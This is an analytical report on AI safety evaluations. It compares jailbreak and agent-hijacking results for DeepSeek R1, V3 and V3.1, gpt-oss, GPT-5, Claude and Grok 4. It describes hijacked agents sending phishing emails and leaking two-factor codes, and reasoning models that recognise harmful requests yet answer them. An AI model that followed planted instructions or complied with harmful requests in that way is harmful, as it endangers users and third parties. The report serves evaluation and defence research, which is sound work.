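DeepSeek does not give the number of HarmBench requests, but every score it reports fits a total of 300. That could be the 200 requests in the Thoughtology tests plus HarmBench's 100 or so copyright items. If so, R1 failed 195 of the 300 when the grader saw its reasoning, including at least 95 of the 200 requests that weren't about copyright. When the reasoning was hidden from the grader, R1 failed 126, and most of those could be copyright items.

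The Thoughtology results can be used to estimate how many of the failures involved copyright. On the 200 requests that did not involve copyright, R1 gave 60 harmful answers and V3 gave 36. Subtracting these from DeepSeek's totals of 126 failures for R1 and 99 for V3 leaves 66 copyright failures for R1 and 63 for V3. The estimate is rough because the two studies used different graders, but it suggests that copyright explains about half of R1's failures and little of the gap between R1 and V3.

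DeepSeek's in-house test supports the same conclusion. Only one of its 28 topics includes intellectual property, and that topic has 40 of the 1,120 questions. Without the filter, R1 still gave more unsafe answers than any other model, about 282 compared with V3's 197. Of those 85 extra unsafe answers, 51 were about illegal and criminal behaviour, a category that does not include intellectual property.

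The defence may explain much of the HarmBench gap between R1 and both o1 and Claude, at least when R1's reasoning is hidden. It does not support the claim that R1 was strong everywhere else.

### Why R1 scored below V3

R1 is more capable than DeepSeek's V3. It solved 79.8% of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition, while V3 solved 39.2%, and it also did better in coding and science. But R1 had the lower safety score, and the two models share a base model.

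On HarmBench without the filter, R1 was 32 points behind V3 when the grader could see its reasoning and 9 points behind when it could not, so most of the gap came from unsafe material in the reasoning. Zhou and colleagues also found R1's reasoning less safe than its final answers on most of their benchmarks. Unsafe reasoning is a real risk in an open-weight model, because anyone who runs the model can read it. But V3 has no such text to grade, so the 9-point gap is the fairer comparison of how often the models' answers were unsafe. DeepSeek does not state whether the grader saw R1's reasoning in the in-house tests. If it did, the 85.9% under jailbreaks may partly reflect reasoning that came before a safer answer.

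That could help explain why both Zhou and colleagues and Ying and colleagues found V3 weaker than R1 under jailbreaks. On direct requests, Zhou and colleagues found that the ranking depended on the subject. For a broad set of requests drawn from government and company policies, 51.6% of R1's responses were safe, compared with 38.8% of V3's. For tasks that misused a tool for running code, V3's responses were safe 82.2% of the time and R1's 49.6%.

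R1 may also have had less safety training than V3. DeepSeek reused only portions of V3's worked examples for R1, and it does not say how many of them dealt with harmful requests. When DeepSeek tested the models in 50 languages other than Chinese and English, it gave full marks for a safe answer, four-fifths for a refusal and nothing for an unsafe answer. V3 scored 75.3 and R1 scored 74.2. On the same scale, the Chinese and English results work out at 80.8 for V3 and 73.7 for R1. V3's advantage was thus mostly confined to Chinese and English, the main languages of DeepSeek's training data. We would expect this pattern if V3 had received more refusal training in those two languages, but it does not prove that V3 did.

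### Does reasoning training weaken refusals?

The remaining explanation is that learning to reason made R1 less likely to refuse. DeepSeek started from V3's base model, which had not yet had V3's safety training, and taught R1 to refuse later, so reasoning training cannot have weakened refusals inherited from V3. It could still have weakened the refusals R1 learned, since the first 1,300 steps of the final stage covered only reasoning tasks. Outsiders cannot check this because DeepSeek publishes capability scores, but not safety scores, for each stage of R1's training.

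Research on other models is divided. *Safety Tax* (2025) found that reasoning training made models less safe. Safety training afterward restored their safety but reduced their reasoning ability. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that even training on harmless reasoning problems made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Their reasoning could also play down the harm in a request, without any jailbreak from the user.

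By contrast, *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can improve reasoning without reducing safety. In this method, software checks whether the model's answers are correct. DeepSeek used it to train R1 on mathematics and coding problems. If the paper is right, R1's weakness probably came from some other part of its training.

A more recent study offers some support for both sides. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested versions of OLMo 3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, from different stages of its training. On one set of harmful requests, the base model gave unsafe answers 39.0% of the time, and a version with reinforcement learning on mathematics alone did so 35.1% of the time. On a second set, the rates were 35.4% and 39.2%. Mathematics training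 had no consistent effect, but the base model rarely refused requests to begin with, so there were few refusals for the training to remove.

Both finished OLMo models had much more training than the base model and were far safer. The reasoning version was still less safe than the ordinary chat version. Its unsafe rate was 7.6% on the first set and 15.3% on the second, compared with 3.9% and 9.8% for the chat version. As Latif and colleagues point out, the two versions also differed in their training data and objectives, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of reasoning. The comparison of R1 with V3 has the same weakness.

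Some models let the user turn reasoning on or off, so researchers can test its effect on safety without changing the weights. Latif and colleagues tested four small Qwen3 models this way, and all four gave more unsafe final answers with reasoning on. The increases ranged from 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, though the result for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, narrowly missed statistical significance. When they also counted unsafe material in the reasoning itself, the increases were larger and clearly significant for all four models.

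*FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) made the same comparison with larger models, using 96 jailbreaks and 120 harmful requests, none of them copyright items. The table gives the success scores for harmful output, so a lower score is safer.

| Model | Direct, reasoning off | Direct, reasoning on | Jailbreak, reasoning off | Jailbreak, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 34.4% | 25.0% |
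| Claude Sonnet 4 | 7.5% | 5.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18.3% | 32.5% | 75.0% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.5% | 30.0% | 56.2% | 63.5% |

Reasoning made Qwen3 less safe on both tests. It made Gemini much less safe on direct requests but much safer against jailbreaks. DeepSeek-V3.1, released after R1, was slightly safer with reasoning on. In the same tests, updated versions of R1 and V3 scored almost the same on direct requests (30.0% and 30.8%), and R1 did better than V3 under jailbreaks (39.6% and 66.7%). R1's original deficit did not persist in DeepSeek's later reasoning models.

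These on-off tests measure what happens when a model reasons before it answers. They cannot show how reasoning training changed the weights, because the model has already had that training in both modes.

*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to track how strongly the model leaned towards refusing as it worked through a request. In many poorly aligned reasoning models, the refusal signal stayed strong during the reasoning and then dropped sharply just before the answer began. These models had recognised the harmful request but answered it anyway. *FlagEval Findings Report* describes a similar pattern in its transcripts. The updated R1's reasoning showed awareness of a possible problem in every case the graders could assess, yet about 32% of its answers still gave details.

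If recognition is intact, repair should be fairly easy, and several experiments suggest it is. Yin and colleagues trained only on the examples with the steepest drops, 1.7% of the usual data, and safety improved about as much. *Self-Jailbreaking* reports that a little training in safety reasoning largely fixed the problem and preserved reasoning ability. Latif and colleagues retrained a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters on just 30 prompts, half of them harmless. Its unsafe rate fell from 15.4% to 9.9%, while its score on a mathematics test fell only slightly, from 93.0% to 92.5%. They ran the training only once, and the same AI model judged both the training and the test.

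These repairs make it harder to treat reasoning training as an explanation separate from developer effort. Reasoning training may weaken refusals, but a developer that checks for the damage can apparently undo much of it with little data. DeepSeek had 12,000 safety prompts, 400 times as many as Latif and colleagues used, so a shortage of data is unlikely to fully explain R1's safety results. The timing and length of its safety training may have mattered more. It is unclear whether such small repairs would hold up under jailbreaks, where R1 did worst.

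## The US government's comparison of DeepSeek with American models

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation has the same weakness as DeepSeek's own comparison, which set R1 without any external protections against rival models that had their companies' protections. The exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss, one of the four American models in CAISI's comparison, which is open-weight like DeepSeek's models. If gpt-oss resisted attacks that worked on DeepSeek's models, open weights and missing filters cannot fully explain their results.

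The DeepSeek models were R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1, which came out in August 2025. The other American models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. According to NIST, CAISI ran 19 benchmarks, some public and some built privately with universities and other federal agencies. Thirteen measured performance. The security tests covered jailbreaks and agent hijacking.

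### Results of the attacks

The rates of 94% for R1-0528 and 8% for the American reference models come from the jailbreak test, which used requests on subjects such as harmful biology, hacking and cybercrime. NIST calls R1-0528 DeepSeek's most secure model, so R1 and V3.1 presumably did no better. Ticong (2025) gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek's models and 5% to 12% for the American ones in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The DeepSeek range starts one point above NIST's 94%, a minor discrepancy given the gap of more than 80 points between the two groups of models.

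CAISI ran the hijacking test in a simulated environment. Agents based on R1-0528 followed planted instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents based on the American frontier models. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. Ticong reports that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models. V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of hijack attempts and the leading American model sent none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

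The ratio of 12 is less informative than these percentages because a ratio depends heavily on the smaller of its two rates. For two-factor codes, DeepSeek's model failed 37% of the time and the American models failed 4% of the time, a ratio of about 9. If the American models had failed 2% of the time, the ratio would have been about 18, even though DeepSeek's model would have been no easier to hijack.

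### The capability of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 in two sizes, with about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes both as reasoning models. In OpenAI's own tests, the larger model beat the company's o3-mini and came close to its o4-mini.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, which covers a later Chinese model, lists CAISI's scores for gpt-oss and DeepSeek's models side by side. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved.

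| Benchmark | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | V3.1 | R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cybersecurity) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 36.0 |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 35.5 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 44.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 89.8 | 90.2 | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 | 83.8 | 77.7 | 82.2 | 81.9 |
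| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 81.3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 | 82.2 | 82.3 | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 73.3 |

gpt-oss scored below V3.1 on six of the eight benchmarks and above it on both cybersecurity ones. It also scored below R1-0528 on six, but by two points or less on SWE-bench Verified and OTIS-AIME. The simple averages are 65.5 for gpt-oss, 66.2 for R1-0528 and 68.2 for V3.1. An average of such different tests is only a rough guide, but gpt-oss was probably a little less capable than V3.1 and about level with R1-0528.

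Because gpt-oss also outperformed DeepSeek's models in cybersecurity, any refusals it gave to hacking requests were not due to weaker hacking ability.

### How well gpt-oss resisted

The 8% in the jailbreak test is an average. If it covers all four American models, gpt-oss answered at most 32% of the requests, the rate it would have if the other three answered none. If Ticong's range includes gpt-oss, the limit falls to 12%. CAISI also stated that the American open-weight model, unlike DeepSeek's models, did not help with most of the requests.

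Even at 32%, gpt-oss would be 62 points below R1-0528. The two models had similar capability, both were open-weight, and both had learned to reason step by step. The bC term in the equation S = a + bC + gE is therefore about the same for both, so some other difference between the models must account for most of the gap. Developer effort is one candidate.

The hijacking result is much weaker. CAISI found gpt-oss at least as robust as every DeepSeek model, so it may only have tied with R1-0528. The frontier models in the twelvefold comparison were GPT-5 and Opus 4, so that figure excludes gpt-oss. A hijacked agent also has to carry out the attacker's task, and a less skilled agent may fail for reasons unrelated to safety. CAISI's hijacking results therefore don't rule out open weights or capability as the main explanation.

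A later test suggests that gpt-oss was indeed the weaker kind of agent. In *How We Evaluate Model Risk*, Hofer, Fischer and Baader ran models as agents against adaptive attackers and scored their risk from 0 to 1,000. In August 2026, gpt-oss-120b scored 316 and GPT-5 scored 221. OpenAI had released the two models within days of each other, so a company-wide level of effort cannot explain the difference. GPT-5 was more capable, and OpenAI may also have trained it more against hijacking or added more safeguards to the service that runs it.

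Differences within the gpt-oss family also leave open the possibility that capability has some effect on safety scores. Cisco compared both sizes of gpt-oss with versions that OpenAI had tuned further for safety work, and found that size did more than the extra tuning to help the models resist single-message attacks. OpenAI designed the tuned versions to label harmful content for other systems, not to chat with users, so the extra tuning wasn't aimed at this test. Still, the result is consistent with size helping modestly when the developer and basic training method stay the same.

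### Filters around the hosted models

The weights of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Opus 4 are not public, and the models were available only through services that their developers controlled. Ticong's claim that CAISI tested locally run weights and not companies' services can therefore be true only of gpt-oss and the DeepSeek models.

NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a later evaluation of another Chinese model, explains how CAISI runs the models it tests. CAISI downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without adding system-level safeguards. It used the American models through cloud services and, for the security tests, left on the safeguards that ordinary customers get. CAISI warned that tests of the Chinese developers' own services might give different results, especially on security.

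If CAISI did the same in 2025, filters could account for a very large part of the gap between R1-0528 and the hosted models. In DeepSeek's own jailbreak test, the company's filter cut R1's unsafe answers from 85.9% to 4.3% without changing the weights. That drop is about as large as the difference between 94% and 8%.

Whether the set-up was fair depends on the question. A business choosing between GPT-5 as OpenAI sells it and a copy of R1-0528 on its own servers would face roughly the risks that CAISI measured. A comparison of how well each company trained its model to refuse would ideally test both models without filters, and only gpt-oss comes close to allowing this.

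A second comparison of open-weight models points the same way. In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025), Cisco's researchers attacked eight such models with 1,024 single prompts each, and then with attacks spread over several turns of conversation. These are the results for four of the models.

| Model | Single-prompt ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 6.4% | 39.7% |
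| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18.1% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 16.7% | 87.0% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.0% | 92.8% |

The smaller version of gpt-oss has a tiny fraction of V3.1's parameters, but it failed about a third as often as V3.1 on single prompts and half as often over several turns. The single-prompt gap is nearly 12 points, with a sampling error of about 3 points, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. An automated judge graded the answers, and Cisco warned that it could err in both directions. The gap Cisco found is also far smaller than CAISI's, and gpt-oss still failed about 40% of the time under sustained attack.

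Open-weight models seem to be less safe on average. The cloud company Ubicloud found in 2026 that the hosted Claude Opus 4.8 was safer than three open-weight models, one of them American. Part of the difference came from the open models' visible reasoning, which sometimes contained forbidden material even when the answer did not. A hosted service can hide its model's reasoning from users.

### The choice of attack

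NIST's summary attributes the 94% to "a common jailbreaking technique". Such a technique is a reasonable test of what a casual attacker could do, but developers know about it too. A model trained against it, or against similar techniques, would score well even if a less familiar attack worked easily. The American models' 8% therefore doesn't show what a determined attacker could achieve. Stronger attacks would probably have narrowed the gap, because R1-0528's 94% could rise by at most six points.

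Testers can reduce this problem by choosing the best attack for each model, as CAISI was doing by 2026. It tried 30 public jailbreaks on each model and reported the most effective. For hijacking, it picked among 31 public attacks using one set of scenarios and measured success on another. Reporting the same results used to pick the best of the 31 attacks would overstate how well that attack works. CAISI also built a system that searched automatically for new attacks suited to each model.

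CAISI helped to analyse a competition in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. NIST's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model failed at least once. Attacks developed against the more robust models often worked on the weaker ones, but the reverse was less likely. Testers who take their attacks from a public collection built against weak models may therefore make strong models look safer than they are.

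Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calls gpt-oss-120b "hilariously easy to jailbreak". Hartford gives no test results, but the claim is compatible with CAISI's figures, since an expert with time to experiment may succeed where a fixed public jailbreak fails. Cisco's multi-turn results lend the claim some support, but in those tests V3.1's failure rate was also twice that of gpt-oss-20b.

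### The age of the models

R1 was released in January 2025 and GPT-5 in August, and a developer can learn about new attacks in seven months. Tom's Hardware noted that CAISI also left out DeepSeek's V3.2, which came out the same week as the evaluation.

The models' ages cannot explain the main results, though. Anthropic released Opus 4 less than a week before R1-0528. DeepSeek released V3.1 about two weeks after gpt-oss, yet CAISI found V3.1 much easier to jailbreak. V3.1 was also less secure than R1-0528, according to CAISI, even though it was newer and beat R1-0528 on five of the eight capability benchmarks, with one tie.

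### Evidence of effort

Some evidence of safety work on gpt-oss does not depend on its test scores. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI retrained the model to be as dangerous as possible, using specialist data and giving it tools such as a web browser. OpenAI compared the retrained versions with its own o3 and with open-weight models including R1-0528. They scored below o3 overall. On tests of biological risk, they scored about the same as or slightly above the best existing open-weight models.

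This substantial work on the particular dangers of open weights measured what an attacker could do by retraining the model. It would not have made the released version better at refusing, so although it shows that OpenAI paid attention to safety, it is little evidence of how much refusal training gpt-oss received.

Chang and colleagues tried to link their results to developers' priorities by reading the companies' technical reports. They noted that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft described steps to make malicious retraining less likely, while DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not acknowledge safety or security. This is evidence about effort that doesn't depend on the scores, but it is weak. The DeepSeek document they cited was the original V3 paper, and the supplement on R1 in *Nature* shows that DeepSeek could do safety work that an earlier paper had not described. Meta's model also did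 worse than V3.1 over several turns, even though Meta had described precautions.

The most natural explanation for the jailbreak gap between gpt-oss and DeepSeek's models is that OpenAI did more safety training. The comparison makes it hard to attribute the gap to capability, open weights, reasoning training or model age. But it doesn't isolate the effect of developer effort, because the companies also used different data and model designs, and neither has published an account of its safety training that would allow a direct comparison.

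### The objection about politics

President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and the agency's duties include assessing "adversary AI systems" and possible foreign influence. CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had re-established the former AI Safety Institute as CAISI in June 2025. When Lutnick announced the results, he said that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". The evaluation also covered cost, adoption and political censorship, and MeriTalk's report focused on the United States outperforming China.

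Hartford, who makes models that don't refuse requests, calls the evaluation a "political hit piece". He accepts that DeepSeek's models are easier to jailbreak, but objects that CAISI used private benchmarks, left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, and tested no older American models. He also points out that CAISI found no spyware or hidden access in the weights. That is a fair answer to people who feared them, though NIST's summary did not allege either.

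He has a good point about the choice of models. One American open-weight model is a small sample, and OpenAI's happened to be unusually resistant. In Cisco's multi-turn tests, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2 both did worse than V3.1. Two older American models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, failed on most of Cisco's prompts in January 2025. DeepSeek would have looked fairly ordinary compared with those models. The results are much stronger evidence of a difference between DeepSeek and the models CAISI picked than of a general difference between Chinese and American AI.

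Hartford explains the jailbreak result by saying that DeepSeek "spent less on safety training", which he describes as a matter of resources. Although he defends DeepSeek, he reaches the same conclusion as its critics at Cisco, and like them he gives no figures for that spending.

The complaint about private benchmarks is harder to settle. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them, but it also stops outsiders from checking the results. CAISI's other publications offer some reassurance. It has reproduced Chinese developers' own capability scores to check that it was running their models correctly, as NIST describes for a later DeepSeek model. When it looked for agents that had found Cybench answers online, it reported three cases for GPT-5, one for o3 and none for the DeepSeek models it checked. Its 2026 tests also include some favourable findings about Chinese models.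 An agency that only wanted to embarrass China probably wouldn't have published this evidence, but the evidence can't show that CAISI's choices in September 2025 were neutral.

DeepSeek's own tests of R1 without added safeguards, published in the same month as CAISI's evaluation, also found that jailbreaks usually worked, as Cisco's tests had in January. CAISI's finding is more credible because organizations with other interests reached similar results.

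Other testers also found V3.1 vulnerable to jailbreaks, but less so than CAISI did. *FlagEval Findings Report* gave jailbreaks of V3.1 a success score of 25% to 34% for harmful output, and Cisco measured 18% for single prompts. CAISI's rate for V3.1 was presumably 94% or more. The results most likely differ because the other two averaged over many attacks, including many that failed, while CAISI reported one that worked. Someone who knew the right technique could jailbreak V3.1 easily, but most attempts by someone who didn't would have failed.

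The hijacking competition had similar results. Attackers succeeded in 5.4% of their attempts on V3.1, less than three times the 2.0% rate on GPT-5. They chose their own methods and targets, so these rates are not directly comparable with CAISI's. But Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a closed American flagship, had the highest attack success rate of all 13 models, at 8.5%. If CAISI had included it among the American frontier models, DeepSeek's agents might have looked much less unusual.

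## Grok 4 before and after xAI added safeguards

Like Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 is a closed American flagship model that did badly in outside safety tests. xAI launched it in July 2025 with very weak protection against harmful requests and added safeguards over the next six weeks. During that time, a security firm attacked the model with and without one particular safeguard. This test avoids most of the differences between companies that complicate the DeepSeek comparisons.

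Earlier Grok models had the same weakness. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (20 August 2025) acknowledges that they had shown "a willingness to facilitate serious criminal activity" and that attackers could hijack them with planted instructions. It gives no rates for those models, so it doesn't show whether Grok 4 was better or worse than Grok 3 at launch.

### The launch of Grok 4

Musk unveiled Grok 4 on 9 July in a livestream that promoted its benchmark scores, as Axios reported in *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several agents at once, scored 44.4% without tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. According to *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior*, that was about twice what Gemini 2.5 Pro (21.6%) and OpenAI's o3 (21%) scored.

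xAI did not publish a system card, the report on testing and risks that leading developers usually release with a new model. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, points out that xAI had signed international commitments in Seoul in 2024 that included openness about risk assessments. Samuel Marks, a researcher at xAI's competitor Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. Like OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss, these would not have made the model any better at refusing.

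On 10 and 11 July, a user of LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, tested the new Grok 4. In *xAI's Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025), the tester reports that the model gave detailed help with chemical weapons, fentanyl, extremist propaganda and suicide methods, and some help with nuclear weapons and growing plague bacteria. Most of the requests were direct, but several came with a weak excuse.

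The post gives examples but not how many requests the tester made or how many Grok refused, so readers cannot calculate an attack success rate. It also includes no evidence that the instructions would have worked, and the tester did not test requests involving malicious code, child safety or advanced biological weapons.

According to the post, summaries of Grok's reasoning often showed that the model had recognised a request as dangerous or illegal before answering it anyway. Yin and colleagues found a similar pattern in the internal activity of other reasoning models. If Grok could already recognise these requests, xAI did not need to make it more capable for it to refuse them.

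By 15 July, the tester had noticed new filters. They blocked some queries about chemical weapons, biological weapons and self-harm, but did not stop any of the methods in the post. The tester spoke with a member of xAI's safety staff the next day and saw no further changes.

Microsoft was also cautious, at first offering Grok 4 only to selected customers, although it had rushed DeepSeek's R1 onto its Azure cloud platform earlier in the year. Citing The Verge, Çıtak (2025) attributes the decision to "ugly" findings from safety testers in *Microsoft tests Grok 4 in restricted Azure preview*. When Microsoft released the model more widely, it turned on its own content filter by default and, in *Grok 4 is now available in Azure AI Foundry*, described a month of joint work with xAI. Microsoft's *Grok 4* (2025), the catalogue page for customers, still described the model as "less aligned" than the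 others Microsoft had evaluated and offered in the same programme. It mentioned lower scores on safety and jailbreak benchmarks without listing them. Microsoft updated that page in September, after xAI published its model card.

### One model, three system prompts

On 14 July, a day before the LessWrong tester reported the filters, the security firm SplxAI published a test of Grok 4 with more than 1,000 attack scenarios. It ran them on the model with no system prompt (standing instructions placed before every conversation), with a basic prompt like those that ordinary software companies write, and with a prompt that SplxAI's software had "hardened" against attack. The table shows scores out of 100 from SplxAI's *Grok 4 Without Guardrails?* (2025), where higher is better. The safety score covers harmful content and misuse, and the security score covers jailbreaks, planted instructions and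 leaks of private data.

| Model | System prompt | Safety | Security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | None | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | Basic | 98.81 | 90.74 |
| Grok 4 | Hardened | 100.00 | 93.60 |
| GPT-4o | None | 18.04 | 33.78 |

This is the closest of all the cases to a controlled comparison. Write S₀ for Grok's safety score without a prompt and S₁ for its score with the basic one. In the equation S = a + bC + gE, the baseline a and the capability term bC are the same in both conditions because the model is the same. Subtracting one score from the other leaves

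S₁ − S₀ = g(E₁ − E₀)

The difference is 98.39 points, and capability cannot explain any of it. Neither can closed weights, reasoning training or the model's age.

The difference in effort, E₁ − E₀, is also tiny. CyberScoop's *Why skipping security prompting on Grok's newest model is a huge mistake* quotes SplxAI's lead researcher, Dorian Granoša, as saying that the gap between chaos and control could be "as small as a few dozen lines of text". If so little work can move a score from almost 0 to almost 99, the score is a poor guide to how much effort a developer has put into safety. It may mainly show whether someone took one step. A constant g is therefore unrealistic, because it assumes that every unit of effort adds the same amount.

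SplxAI sells prompt hardening, so it benefits from showing that models are unsafe without it. But the basic prompt, which a customer could write without buying anything, produced nearly all of the improvement in safety. Hardening added only 1.19 points. Even that small gain is doubtful, because the software rewrites the prompt until the model resists the attacks that originally worked, and testing the finished prompt on those same attacks doesn't show whether the model would resist new ones.

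SplxAI wrote the basic prompt for a finance chatbot. If the prompt told Grok to discuss only finance, Grok could have refused a request about explosives because it was off topic, not because it was harmful. SplxAI also didn't report how often Grok refused legitimate requests. The test shows that a prompt can make Grok withhold harmful answers, but a general-purpose assistant can't avoid harm by refusing to discuss most subjects.

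In August, the same firm, by then called SPLX, tested OpenAI's new GPT-5. SPLX's *GPT-5 Under Fire* (2025) reports these safety scores.

| Model | No prompt | Basic prompt | Hardened prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.57 | 57.15 | 51.57 |
| GPT-4o | 20.06 | 94.54 | 97.62 |

Without a prompt, GPT-5 also scored low (below 14) despite OpenAI's safe-completion training, so Grok's low score doesn't necessarily mean that xAI neglected safety. GPT-5's score may be low partly because a strict grader could count safe partial answers as failures. Still, the difference between Grok's 0.42 and GPT-4o's 18.04 suggests that Grok had weaker trained refusals.

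SPLX's scores also seem to vary between tests for reasons unrelated to the models. GPT-4o's security score without a prompt was 33.78 in July and 81.95 in August. Its August score fell to 52.37 when SPLX added a basic prompt, though one would expect a prompt to raise it. The safety scores are more consistent.

### The August model card

xAI's own solution was also a system prompt. The August model card describes a refusal policy that told Grok to decline requests showing clear intent to cause serious harm, including violent crime, child exploitation, fraud and hacking. The prompt also warned the model about jailbreaks. Separately, xAI used AI-based filters to reject some requests about biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse.

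xAI then tested Grok with thousands of harmful requests and used another model to grade the answers. Rounded to two decimal places, the share of direct requests that Grok answered was 0.00, both in the consumer app and through the interface for software developers (the API). Under jailbreaks, it was 0.00 to 0.01.

In the card, xAI says the policy "greatly reduces" harmful answers, but it does not give Grok's rate without the policy or separate the effect of the prompt from that of the filters. xAI also wrote the questions, and its jailbreaks may have been easier to resist than those of outside attackers. Setting the LessWrong examples beside the 0.00 result is a much weaker before-and-after comparison than SplxAI's, because the test changed along with the safeguards.

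The LessWrong tester apparently used the consumer app, which already had a system prompt. Nolan reports that xAI adjusted its prompts soon after launch, when Grok 4 gave embarrassing answers about its surname and searched for Musk's opinions before answering. Having a system prompt was therefore not enough of a safeguard, probably because the July version lacked an effective refusal policy.

In September, xAI made the policy harder to leave out. The *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), which covers a cheaper model, describes a fixed safety prompt that xAI put before every conversation. Business customers could add instructions after it but could not replace it. Under that arrangement, ordinary customers would be unable to recreate SplxAI's test condition with no system prompt.

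The August fix was less effective for agents. On AgentHarm, a public benchmark of openly malicious agent tasks such as fraud, Grok 4 complied with 14% of requests even with the refusal policy in place. On AgentDojo, which tests agent hijacking, attacks succeeded 2% of the time.

### Did later Grok models get worse?

xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) repeat most of these tests. The table compares the API version of Grok 4 with the reasoning version of Grok 4.1 and the single-agent version of Grok 4.20. Each number is the share of harmful requests that the model answered or, for AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded.

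| Test | Grok 4 (August 2025) | Grok 4.1 (November 2025) | Grok 4.20 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct harmful requests | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Jailbreaks in the user's message | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| AgentHarm | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| AgentDojo | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.33 |

The rise from 0.00 for Grok 4 to 0.07 for Grok 4.1 on direct requests doesn't show a decline in safety, because the two tests covered different languages. While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that its earlier model cards had mistakenly used only the English questions, leaving out its translations into five other languages. The 0.07 covers all six languages. If xAI used the corrected test for Grok 4.20, the fall from 0.07 to 0.00 was a real improvement.

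xAI also changed what its jailbreak figures measure. For Grok 4, it added jailbreaks to harmful requests and counted how many the model answered. In later cards, it counted cases in which a jailbreak made the model answer a request it would otherwise have refused. This change probably explains why Grok 4.1 seems to do better against jailbreaks (0.02) than against direct harmful requests (0.07).

The agent tests look more comparable. xAI renamed the AgentHarm measure from "answer rate" to "violation rate", but each time it ran the tasks without jailbreaks and counted how often the model complied. AgentDojo uses the attack success rate throughout. The system prompt is the important uncertainty. xAI gave Grok 4 a prompt with the refusal policy and tested Grok 4.1 with the prompt it used in its products, but it does not specify the prompt for Grok 4.20. By then, xAI was training the model on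 examples of reasoning about the refusal policy, so the policy was at least partly in the weights. If xAI also removed the policy from the prompt for the tests, the higher rates could reflect a missing safeguard rather than a weaker model.

xAI's automated audit offers a better comparison because it ran all three models through the same kinds of invented scenarios. In these, Grok 4 cooperated with misuse as an agent 16% of the time, Grok 4.1 24% and Grok 4.20 18%. Grok 4.20 was thus about level with Grok 4, which suggests that the AgentHarm increase from 0.14 to 0.30 is at least partly due to a change in the test. The audit used different tasks, though, so it does not rule out a real decline on AgentHarm's.

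No such check exists for hijacking. The rise from 2% to 33% is too large to be rounding or chance. It could mean that Grok 4.20 was much easier to hijack, or that xAI tested it without the earlier warning. xAI does not explain the rise. The Grok 4.20 card repeats a sentence from the Grok 4.1 card that credits safety training with greatly improving the system's robustness, directly below a table that includes the 33%.

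xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August 2026, does not settle the matter because it omits both agent benchmarks. It does report very low rates in chat. Grok 4.6 answered 0.93% of general harmful requests, compared with 1.10% for Grok 4.5. Success against xAI's standard set of jailbreaks fell from 0.73% to 0.04%, but on StrongREJECT, a public test, it rose from 1.5% to 3.9%. Both results are still low, but they moved in opposite directions. One possible explanation is that xAI was better at fixing the weaknesses that its own tests looked for.

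### Where outside testers disagree with xAI

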